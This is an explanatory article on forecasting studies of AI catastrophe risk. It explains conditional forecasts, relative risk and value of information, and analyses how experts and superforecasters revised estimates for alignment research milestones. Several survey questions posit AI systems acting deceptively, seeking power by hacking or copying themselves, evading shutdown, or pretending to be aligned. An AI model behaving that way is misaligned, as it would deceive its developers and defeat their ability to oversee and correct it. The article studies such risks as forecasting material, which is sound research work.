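# How forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe respond to hypothetical alignment research milestones

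## Conditional forecasts and how the size of an update is measured

A conditional forecast is a person's estimate of how likely one event is if another has happened. In the last few years, researchers have used such forecasts to study opinion on the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a disaster close to it. They ask a person how likely the disaster is, and then how likely it would be if a stated event came first, such as a war between major powers, a law requiring tests of AI systems, or a breakthrough in safety research. The difference between the two answers indicates how much the event matters to that person's view of the risk. For research breakthroughs, this difference is of practical interest because people fund and carry out safety research largely in the belief that it makes catastrophe less likely.

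In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people with very different views of the danger to consider a long list of possible events. One event concerned *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to verify that they do. In this scenario, someone has found by 2030 a "theoretical in-principle solution" to the alignment problem, which most people who have thought carefully about it agree should work. A panel of experts would decide whether this had happened. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% today and at 12% in a world with such a solution. That person thinks finding the solution would remove a good deal of the danger. A move from 20% to 19% is harder to interpret. The participant may think that nobody would apply the solution in time, or may have half expected it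 already and counted it in the 20%.

### Who asks and who answers

Much of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters on long-range problems such as AI, biological weapons and nuclear risk. According to its *About FRI* page, FRI builds on the work of its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and produces conditional forecasts of what policies would achieve. Tetlock's earlier Good Judgment Project competed in US government-funded forecasting tournaments. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director summed up the project's finding that in some domains ordinary people could forecast as accurately as experts, or perhaps more so.

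*Superforecasters* are generalists with a strong record of accuracy on short-range questions. FRI compares them with *domain experts*, who mostly work on AI risk, in technical safety research or governance. Nobody has a record of accuracy on questions about the year 2100, because the outcomes are not yet known.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that specialists were the more pessimistic group in FRI's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, especially about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues then deliberately recruited people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The "concerned" group consisted of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the eleven "skeptics" were superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the median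 concerned participant put the risk at 20% and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%.

This way of recruiting makes it hard to tell why an expert and a superforecaster respond differently to the same news. The cause could be what the expert knows, how the superforecaster reasons, or that one of them was already worried. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), FRI's study of which events would most change people's minds about AI risk, lists this among its limitations.

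### Estimate, conditional forecast, relative risk

A forecaster's *catastrophe estimate*, P(U), is their present probability that AI causes the disaster a study asks about. The U stands for "ultimate question". Studies define the disaster differently. McCaslin and colleagues mean a fall of the human population below 5,000 before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause, which includes events that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the year before. Rosenberg and colleagues also count a collapse that begins before 2100 and leaves fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The wording can affect the estimate. One skeptic in the latter study raised theirs partly because they noticed that a collapse this century followed by extinction in the next would qualify.

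The *conditional forecast*, P(U|c), is the catastrophe estimate the same person gives on the supposition that event c happens. Here c will be an *alignment research milestone*: a stated future result in making AI systems do what their developers intend, or in verifying that they do. The *update* is the difference between the conditional forecast and the present estimate. Dividing instead of subtracting gives the *relative risk*:

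relative risk = P(U|c) ÷ P(U)

A relative risk of 0.6 means the forecaster thinks the milestone would remove 40% of the risk; a value above 1 means they think it would increase the risk. The ratio makes it possible to compare a forecaster at 20% with one at 0.1%, whose estimate could fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Averaging the ratios over a group, as McCaslin and colleagues do, gives increases more weight than equivalent decreases, because ratios cannot go below zero but have no upper limit. If one forecaster halves their estimate and another doubles theirs, the average relative risk is 1.25, and the group appears to have become more worried.

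Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could interpret their conditional question in two ways. On the "all-else-equal" reading, the forecaster isolates the effect of the event itself. On the "all-things-considered" reading, the forecaster also considers what kind of world would have produced the event. In their example, strict AI laws might reduce risk, but their passage could also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to force legislators to act, so a forecaster might sensibly report a higher risk without thinking the laws harmful. Based on the written rationales, they believe most participants answered in the all-things-considered way. Similarly, a solution to alignment by 2030 might lower someone's estimate because the solution will be useful, or because a problem solved that soon was probably easier than they had feared. A conditional forecast therefore doesn't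 cleanly measure what research would accomplish.

### Why the forecasts must average out

A forecaster cannot choose these numbers freely. Either the milestone happens or it does not, and the present estimate already covers both cases. Writing ¬c for "c does not happen", the rule is:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(¬c) × P(U|¬c)

The two conditional forecasts, each multiplied by the chance of its case, must add up to the present estimate. FRI relies on this rule when it collects data. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants only for P(c) and P(U|c), and calculated the forecast for the other case. McCaslin and colleagues had their survey software check that P(c) × P(U|c) did not exceed P(U), and request a revision if it did. For example, if someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance, an event a 50% chance, and catastrophe a 30% chance given the event, the product is 15%, and the probability of catastrophe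 without the event would have to be negative.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, gives a milestone a 20% chance, and says the estimate would fall to 6% if researchers reached it. The success branch contributes 0.2 × 6% = 1.2 percentage points to the 10%. The remaining 8.8 points must come from the failure branch, which has an 80% chance, so the estimate on failure is 8.8 ÷ 0.8 = 11%. Success would lower the estimate by 4 points and failure would raise it by only 1, because the forecaster already expected failure.

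If the milestone instead has an 80% chance and everything else stays the same, the success branch contributes 4.8 points, the failure branch must contribute the other 5.2, and the estimate given failure is 5.2 ÷ 0.2 = 26%. A forecaster who says that a probable success would lower the risk from 10% to 6% therefore has to believe that failure would raise it to 26%. Some people may well believe that, but it is a much stronger claim than a reader would infer from the 6% alone.

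Rearranging the rule shows where the difference comes from:

P(U) − P(U|c) = P(¬c) × [P(U|¬c) − P(U|c)]

When a milestone is achieved, a forecaster's risk estimate falls by the gap in risk between a world without the milestone and a world with it, multiplied by the chance they had given to failure. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 11% without the milestone and 6% with it. If one gives the milestone a 20% chance of success, their present estimate is 10%, and it drops 4 percentage points on the news. If the other gives it an 80% chance, their present estimate is 7%, and it drops 1 point. At a 95% chance, the present estimate would be 6.25% and the drop a quarter of a point. All of them think the milestone lowers risk by 5 points, but the optimist's present estimate already includes most of that benefit, so success changes it little. A small update alone therefore can't distinguish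 a forecaster who thinks alignment research doesn't help from one who thinks it helps and will probably succeed.

The rule also limits how far estimates can move, much more tightly for bad news than for good. On bad news, P(U|c) can never exceed P(U) ÷ P(c). A skeptic at 0.1% who gives an event a 10% chance can rise to 1% at most, and Rosenberg and colleagues offer this as one reason why their skeptics expected such small changes. On good news, a forecaster can consistently lower the estimate to zero if the chance of missing the milestone is at least as large as the catastrophe estimate. For the skeptic at 0.1%, almost any milestone meets that condition. But a forecaster who starts at 10% risk and gives a milestone a 95% chance of success cannot go below about 5.3%, even if failure would mean certain catastrophe. A low starting estimate therefore does not require a skeptic to report a relative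 risk close to 1 for an alignment breakthrough.

### Value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wanted to rank questions by how much people would learn from them, which depends on both how likely each answer is and how large an update it would cause. The *value of information* (VOI) of a question combines these into how much a forecaster expects to learn about the catastrophe from its answer. An event that would cause a large update has a small VOI if the forecaster thinks it vanishingly unlikely, as FRI explains in its summary of the conditional trees study.

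McCaslin and colleagues measure learning by the *log score*, a standard way of grading forecasts that takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. VOI is the improvement in log score that a person expects on the catastrophe question from finding out whether c occurs. The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability p lies from an old one q:

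KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. VOI is its average over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(¬c) × KL(P(U|¬c) ‖ P(U))

The most anyone could learn is the answer to the catastrophe question itself, as if from an infallible oracle. The VOI of that answer is the *entropy* of U, the usual mathematical measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event:

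H(U) = −P(U) log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) log(1 − P(U))

Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the *percent of maximum VOI*:

POM VOI = VOI ÷ H(U)

This is the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about the catastrophe that the question should remove, on average. Information theorists call the numerator the mutual information between c and U. Read in this way, the formula reproduces an example that Rosenberg and colleagues published, in which a person at 20% gives an event a 35% chance and would move to 28% if it happened and 15.7% if it did not. The result is a POM VOI of 2.08%, the figure they give. (Their raw VOI of 0.0045 comes out with base-10 logarithms; the percentage is the same in any base.)

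A footnote in the conditional trees report contains a small error. It equates the divergence for a positive answer with the drop in entropy after that answer, but the two are equal only when averaged over both answers. A forecaster can learn something from a single answer and still become less certain. For example, a forecaster who moves from 10% to 11% on hearing that a milestone has failed is slightly closer to 50%.

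For a forecaster who gives catastrophe a 10% chance and the milestone a 20% chance, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.0102 if researchers reach the milestone and 0.0005 if they do not. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives a VOI of roughly 0.0025. Dividing that by 0.325, the entropy of a 10% estimate, gives a POM VOI of about 0.8% for a milestone that the forecaster thinks would cut the risk of catastrophe by 40%.

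It would be easy to see "0.8% of the maximum" in a results table and conclude that alignment progress hardly matters to the person who gave the answers. That would be a mistake. Three invented forecasters, all of whom would be at 6% after success, show how loosely the score follows the update:

| Chance of the milestone | Present estimate | Estimate if reached | Estimate if not reached | Relative risk | POM VOI |
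|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 11% | 0.60 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 6% | 26% | 0.60 | 8.9% |
| 80% | 7% | 6% | 11% | 0.86 | 1.1% |

The same 40% cut in risk scores more than eleven times as high when the milestone is likely, mostly because failure would then be very surprising. The forecaster who starts at 7% and would move by one percentage point on success also scores higher than the one who would move by four. POM VOI is a reasonable guide to which questions are worth watching, but a poor guide to how much good a forecaster thinks a milestone would do. Judging that requires the conditional forecasts for both success and failure.

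Even very good questions score only single-digit percentages of the maximum on this scale, at least when they concern events that people consider improbable. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the most informative question for the median concerned participant scored 5.29%. The researchers illustrate this score with a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, gives an event a 20% chance, and would lower their risk estimate to 6.2% if it happened, a cut of three quarters.

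Raw VOI and POM VOI can rank questions differently. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger mentions a question on whether independent evaluators would find that AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The skeptics gave this roughly a 1% chance, but such a finding would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For a single forecaster with those numbers, the raw VOI is about a seventeenth of that in the 20% milestone example. The POM VOI, about 1.8%, is more than twice that example's, because a forecaster at 0.1% has so little uncertainty to remove. McCaslin and colleagues prefer POM VOI partly because it does not penalize people for starting low.

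FRI's remaining measure, the *value of discrimination* (VOD), is how much a question's answer is expected to narrow the gap between two forecasters' catastrophe estimates. It is negative if the gap is expected to widen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, who is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) will arrive and puts the risk of doom at 60%, and Bob, who puts both at 1%. If it arrived, both would put the risk of doom at 60%, ending their disagreement. If it did not, Alice would stay at 60% and Bob would drop to 0.4%, widening the gap slightly. With the chance of arrival set at 50%, the average of their two estimates, the question has a VOD of about 0.52 against a starting disagreement of 1.28, so they can expect the answer to resolve about 40% of their disagreement.

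## The research milestones that experts proposed

In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events might change people's minds about AI risk. They turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Fifteen of the 21 experts named something directly related to alignment among the best warning signs of extinction.

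Those suggestions had to pass through a question-writing team and a quick screening round before anyone considered them at length. Very few suggestions about research results passed both stages.

### From interview to question

Each interview began with the interviewee's catastrophe estimate and a short discussion of what they thought was driving it. The interviewer then asked for events that the interviewee thought were at least 10% likely to happen by a certain date and that would raise the estimate a lot. If one event followed another, the 10% could be the later event's probability given the earlier one. The interviewee picked the best candidate, or joined several with "and" or "or", added detail, and gave a new estimate assuming it happened. They then did the same for two later dates. The interviewers suggested 2030, 2050 and 2070, but let people who expected fast progress choose earlier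 years. Anyone whose interview led to one of the highest-value questions would receive $1,000.

By default, interviewers asked for events that would raise a participant's estimate. They asked for events that would lower it mainly when the estimate was very high at the start or became so after an event or two, and the researchers admit that they had no very principled reason for this. As a result, several of the research milestones describe a failure, such as no progress in a field or no aligned system by some year. The later surveys asked participants only how likely each event was and what their estimate would be if it happened. For these milestones, the effect of success, meaning that the failure does not happen, therefore has to be calculated with the averaging rule.

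The researchers found the experts through their own funders and contacts, so the group was not a cross-section of people who work on AI. Thirteen of the 21 had direct experience working on AI risk, thirteen put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. It isn't very surprising that such a group was thinking about alignment.

FRI staff and collaborators then *operationalized* the proposals, turning loosely stated events into questions with fixed rules for deciding whether they happened. They tried to keep each expert's intent, but moved thresholds or dropped conditions when the answer would otherwise have been too close to certain. One expert's warning sign was that the heads of safety at four organizations, asked about an AGI trained with existing techniques, would put the chance of extinction at 95%. The finished question requires only a median above 50%. Another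 expert imagined that larger models would do worse on measures of alignment, and that the expert would have personally tried for two months to fix the problem and failed. The finished question keeps the condition about the models and drops the one about the expert's own attempt.

### The milestones

The researchers counted 25 questions about alignment, but only five of those were about progress on particular research agendas. Many of the others were about AI systems misbehaving, politics, or developers' attitudes. The table lists the nine questions that bear most directly on whether alignment research succeeds. Eight came from the interviews, and the researchers took the ninth, about OpenAI, from public forecasting platforms, where it was popular. The dates come from the final rules and sometimes differ from the year in the study's code.

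| Milestone | Date | Who or what decides | Furthest stage in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great technical alignment feat (HP27a) | 2027 | Panel of alignment researchers, or Chris Olah | One-minute screening |
| Major interpretability progress (ZZ27b) | 2027 | Expert panels, a conference prize, accepted papers | One-minute screening |
| OpenAI announces it has solved superintelligence alignment (STQ205/STQ215) | June 30, 2027 | OpenAI | Later survey, superforecasters only |
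| Minimal progress from 2022 research agendas (JL30) | 2030 | Survey of alignment leaders, and conference prizes | One-minute screening |
| Outstanding interpretability progress (MD35) | 2035 | Leaders of Redwood Research | One-minute screening |
| No interpretability progress (ZA40c) | 2050 | Leaders of Anthropic | One-minute screening |
| Alignment found to be difficult (LQ70) | 2070 | Survey of alignment leaders, or a panel | One-minute screening |
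| No aligned AGI (CX70) | 2070 | Capability tests, a panel, a survey of safety researchers | Main survey, both groups |
| High investment, alignment hard, little political attention (VL70) | 2070 | A panel, and mentions in the US Congress | Main survey, both groups |

*Interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, comes up most often. The expert behind HP27a hoped for "some clever approach that routes around alignment problem", or for great feats in understanding large language models. The finished question resolves "yes" in either of two cases. The first is that a panel of alignment researchers agrees that some method has no substantial alignment problems now and would have none if developers scaled it up. A system using the method must also match the best results of 2023 on a standard test of language, Atari games or object detection. The second is that the interpretability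 researcher Chris Olah, or a panel he nominates, judges that progress on language models has reached the 80th percentile of expectations.

ZZ27b is met if two of three things happen. The first is that tools can "meaningfully interpret" the largest publicly deployed language models, according to interpretability experts or a score they have set. The second is that a paper claiming to interpret a state-of-the-art language model wins an Outstanding Paper award at one of three leading machine learning conferences. The third is that someone alters the internal weights or circuits of the largest deployed models and thereby changes their behavior in a predictable, desired way on a task named in advance. This third condition is close to a laboratory test, although the writers add that an accepted conference paper claiming the result might be enough.

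MD35 is met if most leaders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, agree in 2035 that interpretability has reached a 90th percentile outcome relative to what they expected in 2022. By definition, whoever sets a 90th percentile sees a 10% chance of reaching it, which is also the interviewers' minimum. But the percentile doesn't specify how much anyone will understand about AI models, so a forecaster conditioning on MD35 has to guess what a few people at one organization expected. If they expected little, the field could reach the milestone with models still mostly opaque.

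ZA40c instead uses a level of understanding as its threshold. It comes true if Anthropic's leaders say that no tool lets researchers understand the function of the parts of the best transformer models (the design behind current language models) as well as they can understand the layers and filters of convolutional networks, an older design used mainly on images. The expert's prompt, "No progress on interpretability", is much stronger, since researchers could learn a lot about transformers and still fall short of that threshold.

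JL30 began with an expert's worry that the alignment research agendas of 2022 would achieve little. Under the final rules, leaders of alignment organizations from that period would estimate in a 2030 survey how much the work of six named organizations and of independent researchers had cut the chance that someone builds unaligned "transformative" AI (roughly, AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution) before 2100. Some of these leaders would be judging their own work. The question resolves yes if the median estimate is 10% or less and none of the six organizations has won an Outstanding Paper award at the same three conferences. A single award for a paper on any subject would therefore resolve it no, even if every leader surveyed thought the research had achieved nothing.

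LQ70 comes true if the leaders of well-funded alignment organizations in 2070 put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI above 10%, or if someone has proved a central part of alignment to be computationally intractable. The first condition nearly repeats the study's ultimate question, since forecasters would be saying how worried they would be if they learned that specialists were still worried. The specialists might also be worried even if a good solution existed, because developers were ignoring it.

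CX70, "no aligned AGI", is the most careful of the nine. It comes true unless a single AI system meets four conditions by 2070:

- It scores at least 75% on each of 57 subjects in a general knowledge test, and 90% on average.
- It solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.
- A panel finds that it performs well on the best available alignment tests.
- In a survey of leading safety researchers, the median respondent is at least 75% confident that the system is truly aligned and not merely pretending to be, and fewer than 10% of respondents are below 50%.

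A system that satisfied all this would be a real milestone, but the opposite answer is ambiguous. "No aligned AGI" could mean that nobody has built AGI, that dangerous AGI is widespread, or that the systems are safe but a tenth of safety researchers remain unconvinced. A forecaster may well think the risk is low in one of these cases and very high in another, and a single conditional forecast averages over them.

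The expert who proposed VL70 combined technical difficulty with money and politics. It covers the three years after total world spending on computing for machine learning reaches $1 trillion. In that time, more than half of a panel nominated by people who led Open Philanthropy in 2022 must strongly agree that alignment appears difficult and that most systems built in an economically useful way would be dangerous. There must also be no year in that period when members of Congress mention AI safety or alignment about as often as they mentioned Covid in 2021. The expert had also wanted to require that more than 20% of computing power be outside the US and Europe, but the writers left that out. A participant who becomes much more worried on learning that these conditions were met could be reacting to the technical difficulty or to the lack of attention in Congress.

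The remaining question is about a goal OpenAI set in July 2023, to solve the core technical challenges of aligning *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, within four years. It resolves yes if OpenAI publishes a blog post, press release or technical paper declaring that it has met the goal, or that it has "very high confidence" of having done so. OpenAI's own standard was higher and included evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. The resolution rule doesn't require this, so an announcement would count even if nobody outside the company believed it.

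### Belief in success as a stand-in for success

Nearly all of these rules depend on somebody's opinion, because researchers have no agreed test for whether an AI system is aligned. Among the interview questions, the one about larger models doing worse comes closest to an exception. It compares the largest public model's score on an alignment benchmark with that of a similar model a tenth of its size, but alignment experts would choose the benchmark. Rosenberg and colleagues also relied on a panel to judge their "in-principle solution".

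*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, faces the same difficulty. It marks some questions as unresolvable or too hard to resolve. For others, it proposes a "resolution council", a group that would give its subjective judgment where no other source could settle the matter. It describes the line between a question fit for a forecasting tournament and an unresolvable one as fairly arbitrary.

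Relying on opinion changes what a conditional forecast measures. Take an invented forecaster who gives researchers a 20% chance of solving alignment, and who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if they solve it and 12% if they don't. The present estimate is therefore 10%. Now suppose a panel announces that researchers have solved the problem, and the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the panel is right:

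P(U | panel says yes) = 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%

The announcement halves the estimate, whereas a real solution would cut it by four fifths. The survey answer alone would therefore understate how much value this forecaster sees in alignment research. The calculation assumes that the verdict itself does not affect the risk. If developers became less careful after a mistaken verdict, the risk in that case would exceed 12% and the announcement would reduce the estimate by less than half.

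How much this matters depends on who judges the milestone. A forecaster might trust a broad survey with a demanding threshold, as in CX70, and give much less weight to a company's press release about its own work. In STQ205/STQ215, OpenAI is the only judge of its own claim, so a skeptical answer could mostly reflect the forecaster's view of OpenAI.

### What the main survey left out

The researchers wanted about 20 minutes of thought on each question, which would have taken 25 hours per person for all 75 questions, so they screened the list first. Eight skeptical superforecasters spent about a minute answering each question. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well stood in for those experts, ranking the questions and making quick forecasts on their favorites.

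From these answers the researchers kept 13 questions, 11 from the interviews and two from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. They aimed for variety as well as high scores. They included CX70 because its answer seemed likely to narrow the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates more than that of any other question dated after 2030. They included VL70 because the stand-ins ranked it highly. In a supplementary survey, the superforecasters answered two more questions from the interviews, neither about alignment research, and eight more from Metaculus, including the one about OpenAI.

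The main survey included none of the purely technical research milestones from the interviews. It left out the great technical feat, all three interpretability questions, the failure of the 2022 agendas and the difficulty of alignment. Neither group gave a considered forecast on any of these. The experts answered CX70 and VL70, but those questions mix alignment with AI capabilities, spending or politics. The OpenAI question was the only one about success at alignment alone, and no expert answered it.

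The stand-ins were poor guides to the experts' views, so it would be wrong to infer that the experts thought research milestones uninformative. As a check, the researchers had included a question drawn at random from those that both sets of screeners ranked in the bottom half. That question, about AI systems buying goods and services on their own, came second among the questions for 2030 when actual experts answered. McCaslin and colleagues accept that many of the 2030 questions they discarded might have done better with these experts than the average question they kept.

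The screening also relied heavily on value of information, which is low for a breakthrough that people consider unlikely. Such a milestone can fail the screening even if achieving it would greatly change their estimates.

### The questions due in 2027

HP27a and ZZ27b both use the phrase "by 2027", and the writers did not specify whether they meant the start or the end of the year. If they meant the start, less than three months remain as of early October 2026. The rules call for panels but do not name the members, and it is not clear that anyone will rule on either question, though anyone could settle one half of HP27a by asking Olah. FRI posted the ultimate question and four of its indicators to Metaculus and to Manifold, a prediction market, but none of the research milestones. The researchers suggest surveying participants again as questions resolve from 2030 onward.

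NMorrison (2023) opened the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* on Metaculus on July 5, 2023, the date of OpenAI's post. It closes on June 30, 2027, and is scheduled to resolve on July 15. In early June 2026, its 218 forecasters gave such an announcement a 1% chance.

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which it had set up to pursue the goal, in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. The forecasting question remains open, since an announcement from anyone at OpenAI with the authority to publish one would count. But the company has since described alignment as an unsolved problem. *AI progress and recommendations* states that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that "this requires more technical work". *Built for broad benefit* calls alignment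 "a hard research problem" on which OpenAI's researchers will need help from AI systems.

OpenAI may also let the deadline pass without comment. A thinly traded prediction market, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, covers whether the company will admit after 2027 that it does not yet know how to align a superintelligence. A statement that the problem is unsolved but a solution is a few years off would count. Traders have put the chance of such an admission at 23%. Together with the 1% chance on Metaculus that OpenAI will claim success by the deadline, that leaves most of the probability on OpenAI doing neither.

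## How far estimates moved in the conditional trees survey

Experts and superforecasters both gave considered answers on "No aligned AGI" (CX70). On average, experts would think catastrophe more likely if no aligned AGI existed by 2070, while superforecasters would think it slightly less likely.

In July 2023, McCaslin and colleagues paid each of eight superforecasters a fixed fee to answer all 13 survey questions. Eleven concerned experts, drawn from the candidate list for the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, had less time. Each chose to answer either six questions or three, which the researchers assigned at random. As a result, only four to six experts answered any one question. Because the experts' averages for different questions come from different people, a question can look important just because the experts who answered it tend to give large updates.

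The experts' catastrophe estimates averaged 16.8%, and the superforecasters' averaged 0.25%. One superforecaster gave an estimate of 1%, which accounts for about half of the superforecasters' average. The other seven averaged roughly 0.14%.

### Answers on alignment and on harm

The survey also covered events in which AI systems misbehave, do damage or might help others to do it. Five of these make a useful comparison:

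- **CX30:** by 2030, AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, or housing and jobs.
- **ZD30:** by 2030, an inquiry, an expert panel or the developer itself concludes that a leading company's AI system acted deceptively.
- **CQ30:** by 2030, most of an expert panel thinks that people will be able to make a pathogen that threatens human extinction within 70 years, and at least 30% think it could cost under $5 million.
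- **ZA50:** by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $5 million after it seeks power, for example by hacking or copying itself.
- **CX50:** by 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and experts judge that the world's response has barely reduced the danger of a repeat.

In the table, "chance" is the group's average probability that the event happens, and a dash means the report does not give the figure.

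| Question | Experts: chance | Experts: relative risk | Experts: POM VOI | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: relative risk | Superforecasters: POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned AGI (CX70) | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% |
| High investment, alignment hard, little political attention (VL70) | 19% | 4.2 | 10.2% | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% |
| OpenAI announces success (STQ205/STQ215) | – | – | – | – | – | 0.28% |
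| People shut out by AI systems (CX30) | 37% | 1.9 | 1.3% | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% |
| Deceptive AI system (ZD30) | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% |
| Extinction-level pathogens feasible (CQ30) | 25% | 0.8 | 0.18% | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% |
| Power-seeking AI shut down (ZA50) | 54% | 1.4 | 3.0% | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
| A million deaths, weak response (CX50) | – | – | – | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% |

The experts scored the alignment questions highest, while the superforecasters' two highest scores were for CX50 and CX30, in which AI systems have already hurt a great many people. On the 13 questions that both groups answered, CX70 came first among experts and seventh among superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues conclude that superforecasters do not appear to value questions about alignment much, but add that with so few respondents the pattern could be noise.

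Most individual estimates moved much less than the averages suggest. Among superforecasters, the middle half of relative risks ran from 1 to 1.5, both for the questions due by 2030 and for the later ones. The usual response to a warning sign was therefore to leave the estimate unchanged or raise it by up to half. The experts' middle half ran from 1 to 1.2 for the 2030 questions and from 1 to 2 for the later ones.

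### Averages that depend on one person

The superforecasters' relative risk of 13.4 for CX30 comes almost entirely from one participant, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven have an average relative risk of about 1. Three of them would not change their estimates at all, and one would lower theirs. The same participant's POM VOI was 25%, against roughly 0.5% on average for the rest. Without this person, CX30 would drop from second place in the table to the middle of the superforecasters' list. One participant's strong opinion also put CX50 at the top. Among the questions due by 2030, CQ30 scored highest relative to each participant's other answers, although no one's POM VOI for it exceeded 5.2%.

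The researchers defend using simple averages, arguing that an outlier in a group this small may represent a real faction in a larger population. That's a fair point about POM VOI, but simple averaging makes the relative risks unreliable in calculations. If a superforecaster held all the average views on CX30, the event would have a 16% chance and would multiply the risk by 13.4. The product is 2.1, so this branch alone would contribute more than twice the person's total risk estimate, and the risk without the event would have to be negative. The averages for CX50 are inconsistent in the same way. No participant holds such views. The one with the enormous multiplier gave the event a tiny chance, and those who thought it fairly likely gave small multipliers.

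A reader asked why a warning like CX30 would nearly double the experts' estimates, when it might also alarm governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that many of the same experts had taken part in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, and that the concerned group there would *lower* its estimate after a series of escalating warning shots, mostly for the reason the reader gave. The institute suggested that being locked out of banks or elections might provoke less of a reaction than deaths would, or be harder to recover from. It also thought that the few experts who happened to get CX30 might have had less faith in society's response.

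No difference in average POM VOI between two questions was statistically significant in either group. After correction for the number of comparisons, nearly all the p-values were 1. The smallest was 0.638, for the experts' gap between CX70 (14.7%) and a question about declining social institutions (0.25%). The experts' ranking of alignment first is therefore suggestive at best.

Two other results are somewhat firmer. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the experts' answers, CX70 scored higher than the other questions 95% of the time, making it the most stable of the experts' high scores. Experts also found the later questions more informative as a group than the 2030 ones, with an average POM VOI of 5.9% against 0.63% (p = 0.043). This difference still held after removing any one question or respondent. But it applies to the later questions as a whole, which cover AI executives and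 human-level machine intelligence as well as alignment, the subject of two questions.

### If an aligned AGI exists

The survey collected forecasts only for the absence of an aligned AGI, so the averaging rule has to supply the other side. Dividing the rule through by the present estimate, and writing RR for the relative risk, produces:

P(U|¬c) = P(U) × (1 − P(c) × RR) ÷ (1 − P(c))

For the experts, with a 46% chance of no aligned AGI and a relative risk of 1.5:

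16.8% × (1 − 0.46 × 1.5) ÷ 0.54 ≈ 9.6%

For the superforecasters, with 34% and 0.8:

0.25% × (1 − 0.34 × 0.8) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.28%

By this approximate arithmetic, the experts' estimate would fall from about 17% to about 10% if an aligned AGI existed by 2070, and rise to about 25% if it did not. The superforecasters' estimate would rise from 0.25% to about 0.28% with an aligned AGI and fall to 0.20% without one. No forecaster gave these conditional figures, which combine averages taken over different people. The 16.8% covers all eleven experts, but only six of them answered CX70.

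One published figure gives a partial check on the experts' number. McCaslin and colleagues averaged the experts' relative risks for both outcomes of three questions (CX30, ZA50 and CX70). The lowest average was 0.6, for the outcome in which no power-seeking system had forced a shutdown by 2050. The average for an aligned AGI therefore cannot be below 0.6, and 0.6 of 17% is again about 10%.

A cut of roughly two fifths is a large update for a single milestone, but it understates how much difference the experts think an aligned AGI would make. They already gave one a 54% chance, so their present estimate includes about half of the benefit. They put the risk of catastrophe at 25% without an aligned AGI and 10% with one, a gap more than twice the 7-point cut they would make on learning that the milestone had been reached. The remaining 10% is still a considerable risk, but the question requires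 only one aligned system and leaves open what other developers have built.

To explain the superforecasters' reversed sign, the researchers suggest that respondents may have inferred that a world without aligned AGI in 2070 would more likely have no AGI at all than only unaligned AGI. They do not take the answers to mean that aligned AGI makes extinction more likely than unaligned AGI does.

An invented superforecaster shows how this could work. Suppose this person sees three possibilities for 2070:

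| World in 2070 | Chance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 28% | 0.05% |
| AGI, but none that qualifies as aligned | 6% | 0.90% |
| An aligned AGI | 66% | 0.28% |

The first two worlds both count as "no aligned AGI". Together they have a 34% chance and an average risk of 0.20%, and the overall estimate comes to 0.25%. This hypothetical forecaster's estimates match the group's averages, including the relative risk of 0.8, even though they believe AGI is more than three times as dangerous if nobody has aligned it. We can't tell from the survey whether the real superforecasters reasoned like this, but their answer to CX70 is compatible with a strong belief in the value of alignment, so it isn't evidence that they think alignment research is useless.

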